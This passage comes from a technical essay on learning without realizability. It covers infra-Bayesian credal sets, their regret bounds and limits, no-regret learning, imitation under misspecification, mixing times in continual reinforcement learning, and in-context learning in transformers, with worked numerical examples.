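$$0.5\times1.1-0.5\times1=0.05$$

Bob therefore always bets. But Omega knows both answers and can foresee how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right about both with probability 1/4. In every other case, Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. His true expected payoff is

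$$\tfrac14\times1.1-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475$$

or a loss of $47.50 over a hundred rounds.

Ingrid has a credal set that contains every way Omega might choose its question, given the two answers. If she plans to bet on both questions, the worst member of the set gives her the same −0.475. If she plans to bet on A and refuse B, the worst case is that Omega asks A only when she would get it wrong, which gives −0.5. Refusing both gives 0, so she refuses both. She would bet on both if a correct bet won more than $3, because a quarter of the winnings would then exceed the expected loss of $0.75.

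This result assumes that Omega can also predict any randomization. If Bob or Ingrid could bet according to a coin toss that Omega couldn't predict, they would be right half the time and gain $0.05 per round on average.

The example also depends on what Bob leaves out of his hypothesis class. His bets don't change the answers, but they do change which question Omega asks. If he had a hypothesis that Omega picks questions he will get wrong, he could use Bayes' rule to learn to refuse bets. The essay regards this hypothesis as assuming an odd causal structure, but an agent that compared its average winnings from betting and from refusing would also learn to refuse. So the example shows that a Bayesian with a misspecified class can lose, though not that every Bayesian would, and that a credal set can avoid the problem without a model of how Omega chooses questions.

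### Updating a set

Updating each member of a credal set separately by Bayes' rule can make an agent abandon a good plan. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent considers two environments possible, without giving either a probability. The first pays 1 if the agent names the side that landed and 0 otherwise. The second pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

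Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly best. A plan to say "heads" when it lands heads earns an average of 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. A plan to say "tails" instead earns 0.5 and 0.75, so it has the better worst case. But if the agent waits until it sees heads and then considers only the rewards still to come, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

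To prevent this, Appel and Kosoy attach an offset to each member of the set, equal to the expected reward from the outcomes that didn't happen. In the example, the offset is 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second, and with these included the agent still prefers "tails". *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which tests such agents, notes that the offset distinguishes the theory from ordinary credal sets.

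### What the agent can count on

A learning agent has a class of these hypotheses and doesn't know which of them hold. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the guarantee for an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and observes an outcome. A hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of outcome distributions. Its guaranteed value is the best worst-case reward per step:

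$$V(M)=\max_a\ \min_{\mu\in M(a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{reward}]$$

An environment is consistent with $M$ if, after any history, the distribution of outcomes for each action $a$ lies in $M(a)$. Within that limit, the environment can change over time and respond to what the agent has done. If an algorithm has a regret bound of $R(T)$ for the whole class, then for every $M$ in the class and every environment consistent with $M$,

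$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward over } T \text{ steps}]\ \ge\ T\,V(M)-R(T)$$

If the environment is consistent with several hypotheses, the inequality holds for each of them, so the agent can count on the highest of their values.

For example, suppose that under the best hypothesis that holds, one lever pays at least 0.7 on average and the other lever's payoff is unconstrained. With a regret bound of $10\sqrt T$, the agent earns an average of at least 0.69 per step over a million steps. If the other lever really pays 0.95, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find this out.

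This is a weaker form of realizability, because the class must contain a set that the environment satisfies rather than an exact description of the environment. A designer can always meet this condition by including the set of all environments, but that set alone guarantees only the lowest possible reward. The guarantee is useful only if the environment also satisfies a set in the class with a high value. When every credal set has one member, the condition is ordinary realizability.

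The designer also has to obtain suitable sets. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) argues that, for prediction from fixed data sets, one can infer a credal set from several different training sets. It derives error bounds for finite hypothesis classes with and without realizability. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (Cuzzolin, 2024) examines what realizability should mean when the training and test distributions are different members of one credal set. This allows the distribution to change after training, but only to another member of the set.

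Traps remain a problem. An ordinary environment is a credal set with one member, so the two-door class is also a class of credal sets, and it is still not learnable. A designer could instead put both environments into a single set. An agent that opens a door at random then has an expected reward of 1/2 per step in either environment. No policy can guarantee more, so the agent's regret is zero, but only because the standard is lower. The agent still has a one-half chance of ending up in the bad room forever.

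Matolcsi reports a theorem by Kosoy for environments with finitely many states, some of which the agent may not be able to observe directly. A class of credal sets over such environments is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the set. This is the communicating condition with the added requirement that Murphy can't prevent the agent from reaching any state.

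### How a learner meets the guarantee

When there are only a few levers, the agent only needs to pull the one with the highest average reward so far and occasionally try the others, less and less often. Suppose lever A is guaranteed to give at least 0.6 on average and lever B has no guarantee. Murphy might make B give 1 for its first 1,000 pulls and 0 from then on. The agent keeps pulling B until B's average falls to 0.6, after about 1,667 pulls, and then switches to A. About 667 of the pulls on B gave nothing, but the agent's overall average never fell below 0.6 by more than the small loss from exploring. Matolcsi uses this argument to prove that the agent's average regret goes to zero.

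This method is impractical when there are very many actions. Kosoy therefore assumes that the credal sets depend on a few unknown parameters. In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. One group of drivers goes either to the beach or to the cinema, and another group crosses both routes. The average number of drivers in each group is fixed but unknown, while the split between beach and cinema can change unpredictably, even in response to the lights. If the lights at both junctions have the same timings, the total waiting time doesn't depend on the split, so the city only needs to learn the two averages.

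Her algorithm is optimistic. Among the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the outcomes allow it to rule out more. Over $N$ rounds, the regret is at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{R}{S}\,D^2\,W^{5/6}\sqrt N\Big)$$

plus a term that hardly grows with $N$. The $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. $D$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and $W$ is the number of independent linear equations that each credal set imposes on the average outcome. $R$ and $S$ describe the geometry of the sets. $R$ behaves like a condition number, which measures how much small errors can grow, and $S$ is close to zero when a credal set barely touches the range of possible outcomes. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound and can be infinite.

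The regret grows only like $\ln N$ if there is a positive gap. A positive gap roughly means that whenever a hypothesis leads the agent to take a bad action, its predictions for that action differ from the true credal set by at least some fixed amount. Kosoy also proves that any $\sqrt N$ bound in terms of these quantities has to depend on $D$, $R$ and $S$, but leaves open whether it has to depend on $W$.

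Her bound covers hypotheses expressed as equations, such as "the two kinds of trip add up to this average". Hypotheses expressed as inequalities can be much harder to learn. In one family of examples with $d$-dimensional actions, regret can grow at least as fast as $N^{(d-3)/(d-1)}$. For $d=21$ this is $N^{0.9}$, so reducing the average regret tenfold could take ten billion times as many rounds.

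### Faster rates and their computational cost

Appel and Kosoy improve these results when there are finitely many actions and outcomes. They reduce the factor $D^2$ to $D$, which matches the best dependence known for ordinary linear bandits. They also treat environments with $S$ states and $A$ actions that reset after $H$ steps, where Murphy chooses the distribution of the next state and reward from a credal set at every step. If Murphy can always keep the expected reward for the rest of an episode to at most 1, the regret over $T$ episodes is at most

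$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\big)$$

The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$ and had an extra factor of $H$ because it didn't limit the reward in this way. If we ignore that factor, constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes smaller than the earlier one after about $S^7A$ episodes. With six states and two actions, that is about 560,000 episodes, so the improvement mainly matters for long runs.

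To make predictions, their agent uses an algorithm that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's forecast. If the forecast is far from every distribution that a true hypothesis allows, that hypothesis's bettor makes a profit on average. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so no bettor can profit forever. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the forecast's squared Hellinger distance from the credal set of a true hypothesis adds up to at most

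$$\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

over the whole run, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of hypotheses. For 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is about 12.2, however long the run. It plays the same role as the bounded-loss inequality does for a Bayesian mixture.

A forecast can be consistent with a true credal set and still be too optimistic. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0.8, and a true hypothesis implies only that the reward is at least 0.7. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor never profits from the error. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the forecast reward is higher than the actual reward. For a million steps and $\delta=0.01$, this limits the average overestimate to about 0.005 per step.

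The agent must also choose actions that either earn a good reward or help it distinguish its hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while its remaining hypotheses stay within a permitted difference from its forecast. If this coefficient shrinks like some power of the permitted difference, and the agent can forecast well enough, its regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

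These bounds are stated in terms of the number of observations and don't account for computing time. The algorithm for environments with states is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any efficient algorithm has regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ in those environments. The theory was motivated by agents too small to represent their environments. Such agents also have limited computing power, so the theorem doesn't yet provide a practical method for them.

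### How detailed the sets must be

Matolcsi concludes that the guarantees are fairly weak, though better than those of classical learning theory. His main objection is that an agent can meet the guarantee for every set in its class and still behave foolishly in an environment that isn't hostile.

For example, suppose an agent loses 3 points for each bad observation and 1 more for taking a foolish action, which doesn't affect what it observes. The agent's sets only limit how likely a bad observation is at each step. It takes the foolish action only while good and bad observations strictly alternate. If a set lets Murphy choose every observation, he can make the agent lose 3 points per step by making them all bad. If he alternates them, the agent loses an average of only 2.5 per step, 1.5 from the observations and 1 from the foolish action. Under the other sets, chance soon breaks the alternation.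 The agent therefore has low regret for every set, but if the real environment happens to alternate, it takes the foolish action forever.

A more detailed set solves this. If the class includes "every second observation is good", an agent with low regret can't lose more than about 1.5 per step in the alternating environment, which rules out the foolish policy.

The set doesn't have to describe the environment exactly. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the bad observations come exactly at the square-free positions, which are those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1 and make up about 60.8% of all positions. With the same loss values as before, an agent that takes the foolish action throughout this sequence loses about 2.82 per step. A simple set requires only that the observations at positions divisible by 4 or 9 are good. It allows bad observations at two thirds of positions,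 so the guaranteed loss is at most 2 per step, and the agent has to avoid the foolish action. But if the foolish action added only 0.1 to the loss per step, the agent would lose about 1.92 per step, which is within the guarantee, so ruling out smaller mistakes takes more detailed sets.

It's unclear whether an agent much smaller than the world could hold enough detail. Matolcsi imagines an agent that knows the stove burns but has no explanation for a run of good luck. If it has more good luck than it would expect from Murphy under any of its sets, the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

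A commenter replied that an agent might have good reason to touch the stove, since exploring things that look harmful sometimes leads to discoveries. The commenter also argued that a natural optimistic algorithm would touch it only if doing so could help under some plausible hypothesis. But Matolcsi's objection is to the guarantee, and the commenter agreed that low regret alone doesn't rule out touching the stove. The commenter then proposed a stricter standard that might rule it out, but found that its requirements conflicted when two true hypotheses had different best policies.

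Another proposal is to add sets that limit how bad everything else can be on average over a chosen period. With any fixed period, an environment with longer and longer runs of bad luck, like the earlier doubling runs, eventually violates the limit. If the period is the agent's whole life, testing the hypothesis may do the agent too much harm. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life. The agent could check this only by spending half its life getting burned.

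A misleading prior can also make an agent act badly. Matolcsi describes an environment that sends messages in Morse code, promising a large reward if the agent keeps taking a low-reward action until some later date. Each promise is false and is followed by another. If the prior gives little weight to any explanation of the messages except that they are true, a Bayes-optimal agent can keep complying for a substantial part of its life. He argues that the same can happen to an agent that uses credal sets, though a prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent it in both cases.

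### Worst case or average case

An agent could avoid some of this pessimism by averaging over the members of a credal set, but this would leave it with a single precise hypothesis, because an average of probability distributions is itself one distribution. For example, if the agent treats the unknown odd bits as fair coin flips, it is practically certain that between 49% and 51% of the first million odd bits will be 1s, even though it has no evidence about them. The credal set allows any share from 0 to 100%.

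Kosoy's earlier objection that Bayesian agents dogmatically assume a computationally simple world also applies to such averages, so average-case guarantees may not hold in the real world. This is a good reason not to rely on the average, but it doesn't show that planning for the worst case leads to better decisions. If the odd bits are fair coin flips, an averaging agent profits from favourable bets that an agent with only the credal set refuses.

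### Competing with fixed strategies

No-regret learning avoids the realizability assumption in another way. The learner chooses a set of strategies for comparison, and its average reward must approach that of the best strategy in the set on any sequence of data. The bounded-loss inequality is a guarantee of this kind for log loss. For an agent that chooses among $K$ levers and sees only the reward of the one it pulls, the best possible regret over $N$ rounds is about $\sqrt{KN}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.003 per round for ten levers and a million rounds.

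When there are few actions, this guarantee is better than the one for credal sets. It needs no hypotheses, and if some lever is sure to give an average reward of at least 0.7, the best lever in hindsight gives at least that much too. Kosoy accepts that such methods are enough when there are few actions. With infinitely many actions, these methods need rewards to vary in a regular way from one action to another. The traffic example doesn't meet this condition, because drivers might change their routes abruptly when a light's duration passes some threshold.

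The comparison also becomes less meaningful when actions affect later data. Ordinary regret is based on what another strategy would have earned on the data the agent actually saw, but that strategy might have led to different data. For example, an agent might play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

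Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 per round. Its opponent also cooperates every round, and defecting against those same moves would have earned 5, so the agent's regret is 2 per round. Defecting earns at least 1 more per round than cooperating against any fixed sequence of opponent moves, so a no-regret learner must cooperate in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. Tit-for-tat then defects in nearly all rounds, and the learner's average reward falls to 1.

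A credal set can describe how the opponent responds to the agent's moves. Suppose a hypothesis says that the opponent cooperates whenever the agent cooperated in the previous round, and leaves its other moves open. The best worst-case policy is to keep cooperating, which guarantees 3 per round after the first. Defecting once would earn 5, but Murphy could then make the opponent defect in the next round, and the agent would get 0 for cooperating again, an average of 2.5 over the two rounds. If this hypothesis belongs to a learnable class, the agent's long-run average reward against tit-for-tat is at least 3.

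A stricter standard would compare the agent with what the best policy in hindsight would have earned, including that policy's effects on later data. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of environments with credal sets in which regret by this standard must grow exponentially with episode length. They avoid this by comparing the agent with the guaranteed value of a true hypothesis, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) describes as an easier standard. An agent that meets it can still earn much less than the best policy would have if the environment is less hostile than the agent's hypotheses allow.

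## Simulations and experiments with learning agents

Experiments can show how much damage slow mixing, a bad prior or a false model does in a particular system, and whether it is enough to matter, which theorems often leave open. They can't establish a guarantee, because another environment, prior or training method might give a different result.

### A worst-case agent against Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents what it calls the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles only problems without states, such as repeated choices between levers. When given ordinary probabilities instead of sets, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent, as it should.

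In the first comparison of a Bayesian and an infra-Bayesian agent, lever 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and it loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the better lever. A Bayesian agent that is certain lever 1 is better can lose up to 0.5 per step.

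This difference depends on the choice of opponents. Each Bayesian agent in the test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull lever 2. They argue that the agent is right never to switch to lever 1, however high its rewards, because an adversary might be luring the agent. But the no-regret methods in the previous section also guarantee an average of at least 0.4 in the long run, and a learner using such a method will switch to lever 1 if it keeps giving higher rewards.

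The second test is Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing \$1. A predictor has put \$10 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that one. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. However, it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

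In the third test, one lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The trap is that in a risky world, each pull of the 70% lever also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts the safe and risky worlds in one set without assigning them probabilities, while each Bayesian agent gives the risky world a prior probability. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

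| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. With the wrong prior, the Bayesian agent typically keeps pulling the dangerous lever until the first catastrophe, because a few dozen safe pulls look much the same in either world. Thompson sampling barely helped, with a median regret of 595.2. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, which means it pulled the worse lever on 99 steps out of 100.

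The better-paying lever earns 0.4 more per pull than the other one in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky world. An agent that maximizes expected reward should therefore avoid it whenever the risky world has a probability above 4%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 1% pulls it, but one that started at 50% would have been cautious too. The test shows how much reward an agent with a badly wrong prior can lose when the first clear evidence against that prior is a disaster. It doesn't involve non-realizability, because the true world is always among the Bayesian agent's hypotheses.

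### Resets for a learner that can't copy its teacher

An imitation learner tries to perform as well as an expert by studying demonstrations. Proofs about such learners usually assume that the learner could carry out the expert's policy, which is realizability for policies instead of environments. This assumption can fail when, for example, a robot has different joints from the person it imitates or can't see something the person can. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption.

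The learner uses inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between finding a reward function on which the expert scores much higher than the learner and training the learner to get more of that reward. This training can require a great deal of exploration. Earlier methods reduced it by resetting the learner to states from the expert's demonstrations, where practice is more useful.

This can fail if the learner can't reach those places by itself. Suppose an expert crosses a gorge on a rope. A robot that can't balance on the rope could take a footbridge instead, but if all its practice starts on the rope, it may never find the bridge.

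Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested three reset strategies on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In one version a barrier blocked the expert's route, and in another a time limit kept the robot from reaching the second half of the maze. They reset the robot to the real starting point, to the expert's states, or to states visited by the best policy the robot could carry out. The last strategy gave the fastest learning, and it was the only one that solved the maze when the mismatch with the expert was more severe.

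Other tasks changed the lengths of the learner's limbs and the range of its joints. The learner's body then didn't fit the expert's states, so it couldn't be reset to them. Resets to states from the best feasible policy again sped up learning compared with starting from the beginning. Learners that only copied the expert's recorded actions performed poorly in both sets of tests.

As in the Mentee test, the winning learner had information that the others lacked. Someone who has data from the best feasible policy has already solved much of the problem. In practice, the data might come from mediocre demonstrations by a robot of the same build. According to the paper's analysis, such data help if they cover the states that the best feasible policy visits. If that policy spends 10% of its time in a corridor and only 1% of the data come from there, the coefficient that measures poor coverage is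 at least 10. If none of the data come from the corridor, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

With unlimited demonstrations and resets to the expert's states, they prove that the learner's total reward over $H$ steps falls short of the expert's by at most

$$H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\epsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error in training the policy, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $n$ is the number of rounds. The remaining quantity, $\epsilon_\Pi$, compares the best possible one-step improvements in the expert's states with the best the learner can make, in the worst case over policies and rewards. More training can't reduce it. For 100 steps and $\epsilon_\Pi=0.05$, it contributes a loss of 5.

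The second term is small only if training is very accurate. The paper suggests $\epsilon=1/H$, but the term then equals $H$, which is the most the learner could lose when rewards are between 0 and 1. Without some condition on the problem, efficient learning may be impossible. The paper cites a theorem that the number of queries can grow like $2^H$, even if the learner can ask the expert for the exact value of any action. For a 50-step task, that is about $10^{15}$ queries.

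Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that their condition doesn't measure whether a policy can recover from a mistake. For example, $\epsilon_\Pi$ doesn't reflect the fact that no policy can recover from one wrong step on a cliff.

### Mixing time when tasks follow one another

A learner without resets has to wait for each part of its environment to recur. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) measured how long this takes as tasks become longer and more numerous.

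Researchers joined seven Atari video games into one continuing environment. The agent plays one game for a fixed number of steps, then moves to another at random. It knows which game it is in and uses a policy already trained for that game. The researchers measured the "return mixing time", the number of steps the agent needs before its average reward stays within a chosen tolerance of its long-run average. The strict definition uses the worst starting state, but they averaged over a sample of starting states.

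With 1,000 steps per game, the time grew about linearly as the number of games increased from two to six. With all seven games, it also grew about linearly as the number of steps per game increased from 1,000 to 30,000. In a similar test with five simulated robots, the time also grew about linearly with task length.

Other researchers often train agents on six games for 50 million steps each. Riemer and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that measuring a policy's average reward in this setup to within 5% would take about 15 billion steps, or 50 passes through all six games. Measuring it to within 10% would take about 5 billion steps. Both estimates assume that the linear trend continues to tasks more than 1,600 times as long as any the team tested.

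They also give a theorem that mixing time must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of states in any family of problems that meets their definition of "scalable". One step connecting mixing time to the diameter is wrong as written. They define the diameter by expected travel time and then apply a result that the mixing time is at least half the diameter, but in that result the diameter is based on the number of steps on the shortest path. The earlier building with a special room, which has a mixing time of 1 and a diameter of 1,000, is a counterexample to their version. The measurements don't depend on this step.

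Their analysis excludes traps by assuming that the effect of the starting state eventually disappears under every policy. They say that adding a tiny probability to every transition makes any problem satisfy this assumption while barely changing the average reward. The two doors are a counterexample. If the agent can very occasionally slip from one room to the other, its long-run average reward is 1/2 whichever door it opens, instead of 1 or 0.

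Slow mixing matters for learning because algorithms can't practically wait for mixing to finish before they update. They update on recent data, which come mostly from the current task, so they can improve at that task while getting worse at the others. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

In one small grid-world experiment, agents moved through a 10 × 10 × 10 grid towards a goal and got a reward of 1 for each step that brought them closer. A perfect policy therefore earned 1 per step and random movement earned 0.5. The experiment varied the number of goals from 1 to 1,000 and the time between changes of goal from 100 to 10,000 steps, with 300 agents trained in each condition. With one goal, the agents learned it almost perfectly. Performance fell as the number of goals rose to about 30, then partly recovered, probably because new goals were increasingly similar to old ones.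 With many goals and long periods between changes, the agents did little better than chance.

It's unclear how much of this is forgetting. According to the description of the method, training lasts 10,000 steps in total. If the goal changed every 10,000 steps, an agent would train on only one goal and fail on the others because it had never practised them. But according to the discussion of the results, total training time rises with the number of goals, which would make forgetting a more likely explanation.

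The Atari measurements can't settle this either, because the policies measured were no longer learning. Riemer and colleagues rely on earlier experiments for evidence about learning in Atari. In those experiments, agents trained on several games in turn were unstable and did worse than agents trained on one. Riemer and colleagues suggest estimating the long-run distribution of states directly. In some small problems, a standard algorithm with this change had lower regret than the usual versions as the problems grew.

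### Longer memory and slower evaluation

Many newer agents base each action on a long stretch of recent history, called the context. In *Balancing Context Length and Mixing Times for Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Riemer, Khetarpal and colleagues (2024) prove a link between context length and mixing time in large, partially observable environments with hidden subtasks. A longer context lets the agent use more of the past, but it can also slow learning by increasing the time the agent needs to evaluate its policy.

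For example, the earlier robot could evaluate its route quickly because the television didn't affect its reward. But suppose a policy with more inputs happens to turn left during one channel's programmes and right during another's. If the channel changes once a week, it takes many weeks to measure how well this policy does on average, so the extra input slows evaluation even if it has nothing to do with the task.

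The experiments also covered transformers, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. The details below come from a machine-written summary by AI Paper Reviewer, so they are less certain than the theorem. The tests used contexts of up to ten steps, with 100 runs per condition. Longer contexts generally came with longer mixing times, especially among agents that earned high rewards. But agents with a context of one step never reached the higher reward rates.

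In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), increasing the context from 2 to 32 steps improved performance slightly. The paper mentions longer training and a risk of instability as drawbacks, but it compares performance rather than mixing time.

In another of the 2024 experiments, according to the same summary, transformers learned to imitate recorded policies that each used only the current observation. The transformers needed longer contexts than the policies they imitated, particularly when those policies were still learning during the recording. A plausible reason is that the current observation doesn't show which policy produced the data, so the transformer has to infer it from earlier actions.

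### Inferring the source from the context

Language models make the same kind of inference. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in texts from many sources. Each text usually comes from one source, so the training data are non-ergodic, like the two-coin process. But the model is trained on many runs instead of one, so it can learn what the possible sources are. It can then infer the source of a new text from the beginning of that text. This improves its predictions for the rest of the text without changing its weights, which is one form of in-context learning.

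Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that successful pretraining necessarily produces in-context learning. To minimize training loss, a network must make the best possible prediction at every position, given everything before it. For a mixture of sources, the best prediction is the Bayesian mixture's. They calculated the expected loss of this prediction at each position for several artificial sources, trained small transformers on the same sources, and found that the networks' loss approached the calculated curves.

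In one experiment, each training sequence comes from one of $N$ coins with evenly spaced biases. With three coins, the biases are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the sequence comes from the fair coin, the ideal predictor's expected loss starts at 1 bit, rises to about 1.02 bits after one flip and reaches 1.03 after two. It rises because the first few flips make a biased coin look more likely, then falls back towards 1 bit as evidence for the fair coin accumulates. The trained networks showed the same rise and fall.

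The number of coins, $N$, affects how fast the model learns from context. With three coins, the excess loss on the fair coin eventually falls exponentially. As $N$ grows, the excess loss averaged over all coins approaches $1/(2\ell)$ nats after $\ell$ flips, or about 0.007 bits after 100 flips. A model's performance on one source therefore depends on which other sources were in its training data.

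A second experiment imitates two books. Both contain the same filler words, but "Mr." is always followed by "Dursley" in one and by "Wonka" in the other. A trained network predicts the name with low confidence the first time and with near certainty after the name has appeared once. This ability emerges fairly suddenly during training. In transformers, researchers associate that change with induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Riechers and colleagues saw the same sudden change in a recurrent network.

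All of these tests use sources that were in the training data. Riechers and colleagues leave other sources to future work, and their theory implies much less about them. Suppose a network trains only on coins with biases of 1/4 and 3/4 and then sees a fair coin. As in the earlier example with these coins, an exact Bayesian would usually be confident in one of the two wrong biases, so its expected loss would rise with more context, from 1 bit per flip towards 1.21.

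A real network might do better or worse than that. A thousand flips split about evenly between heads and tails have a probability below $10^{-50}$ under either training coin, so the network would never see such a sequence in training. Its training loss would be practically the same whatever it predicted there. Its predictions on a long run of fair flips therefore depend on how it generalizes, which the calculated curves don't show.

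Some work on agents goes beyond the training tasks. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes transformers that receive a record of interactions with an unfamiliar task and predict good actions for it, and says that two earlier methods produce near-optimal policies on new tasks. But a new task can closely resemble the training tasks, so success on it doesn't show that the agent could handle a different kind of environment.

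The mix of training tasks also affects whether an agent uses its context. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses between two actions after seeing which of two contexts it is in. If the training tasks are balanced enough, a standard learning algorithm provably finds the policy that follows the context. If they are too unbalanced, the agent develops a fixed preference for one action and generalizes badly.

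For example, suppose the better action gives a reward of 0.6 and the other gives 0.4, and action 1 is better in 90% of training episodes. An agent that always takes action 1 averages 0.58 in training, only 0.02 less than one that reads the context. If action 1 is better in only 10% of episodes after training, the same agent averages 0.42, while the agent that reads the context still averages 0.6.
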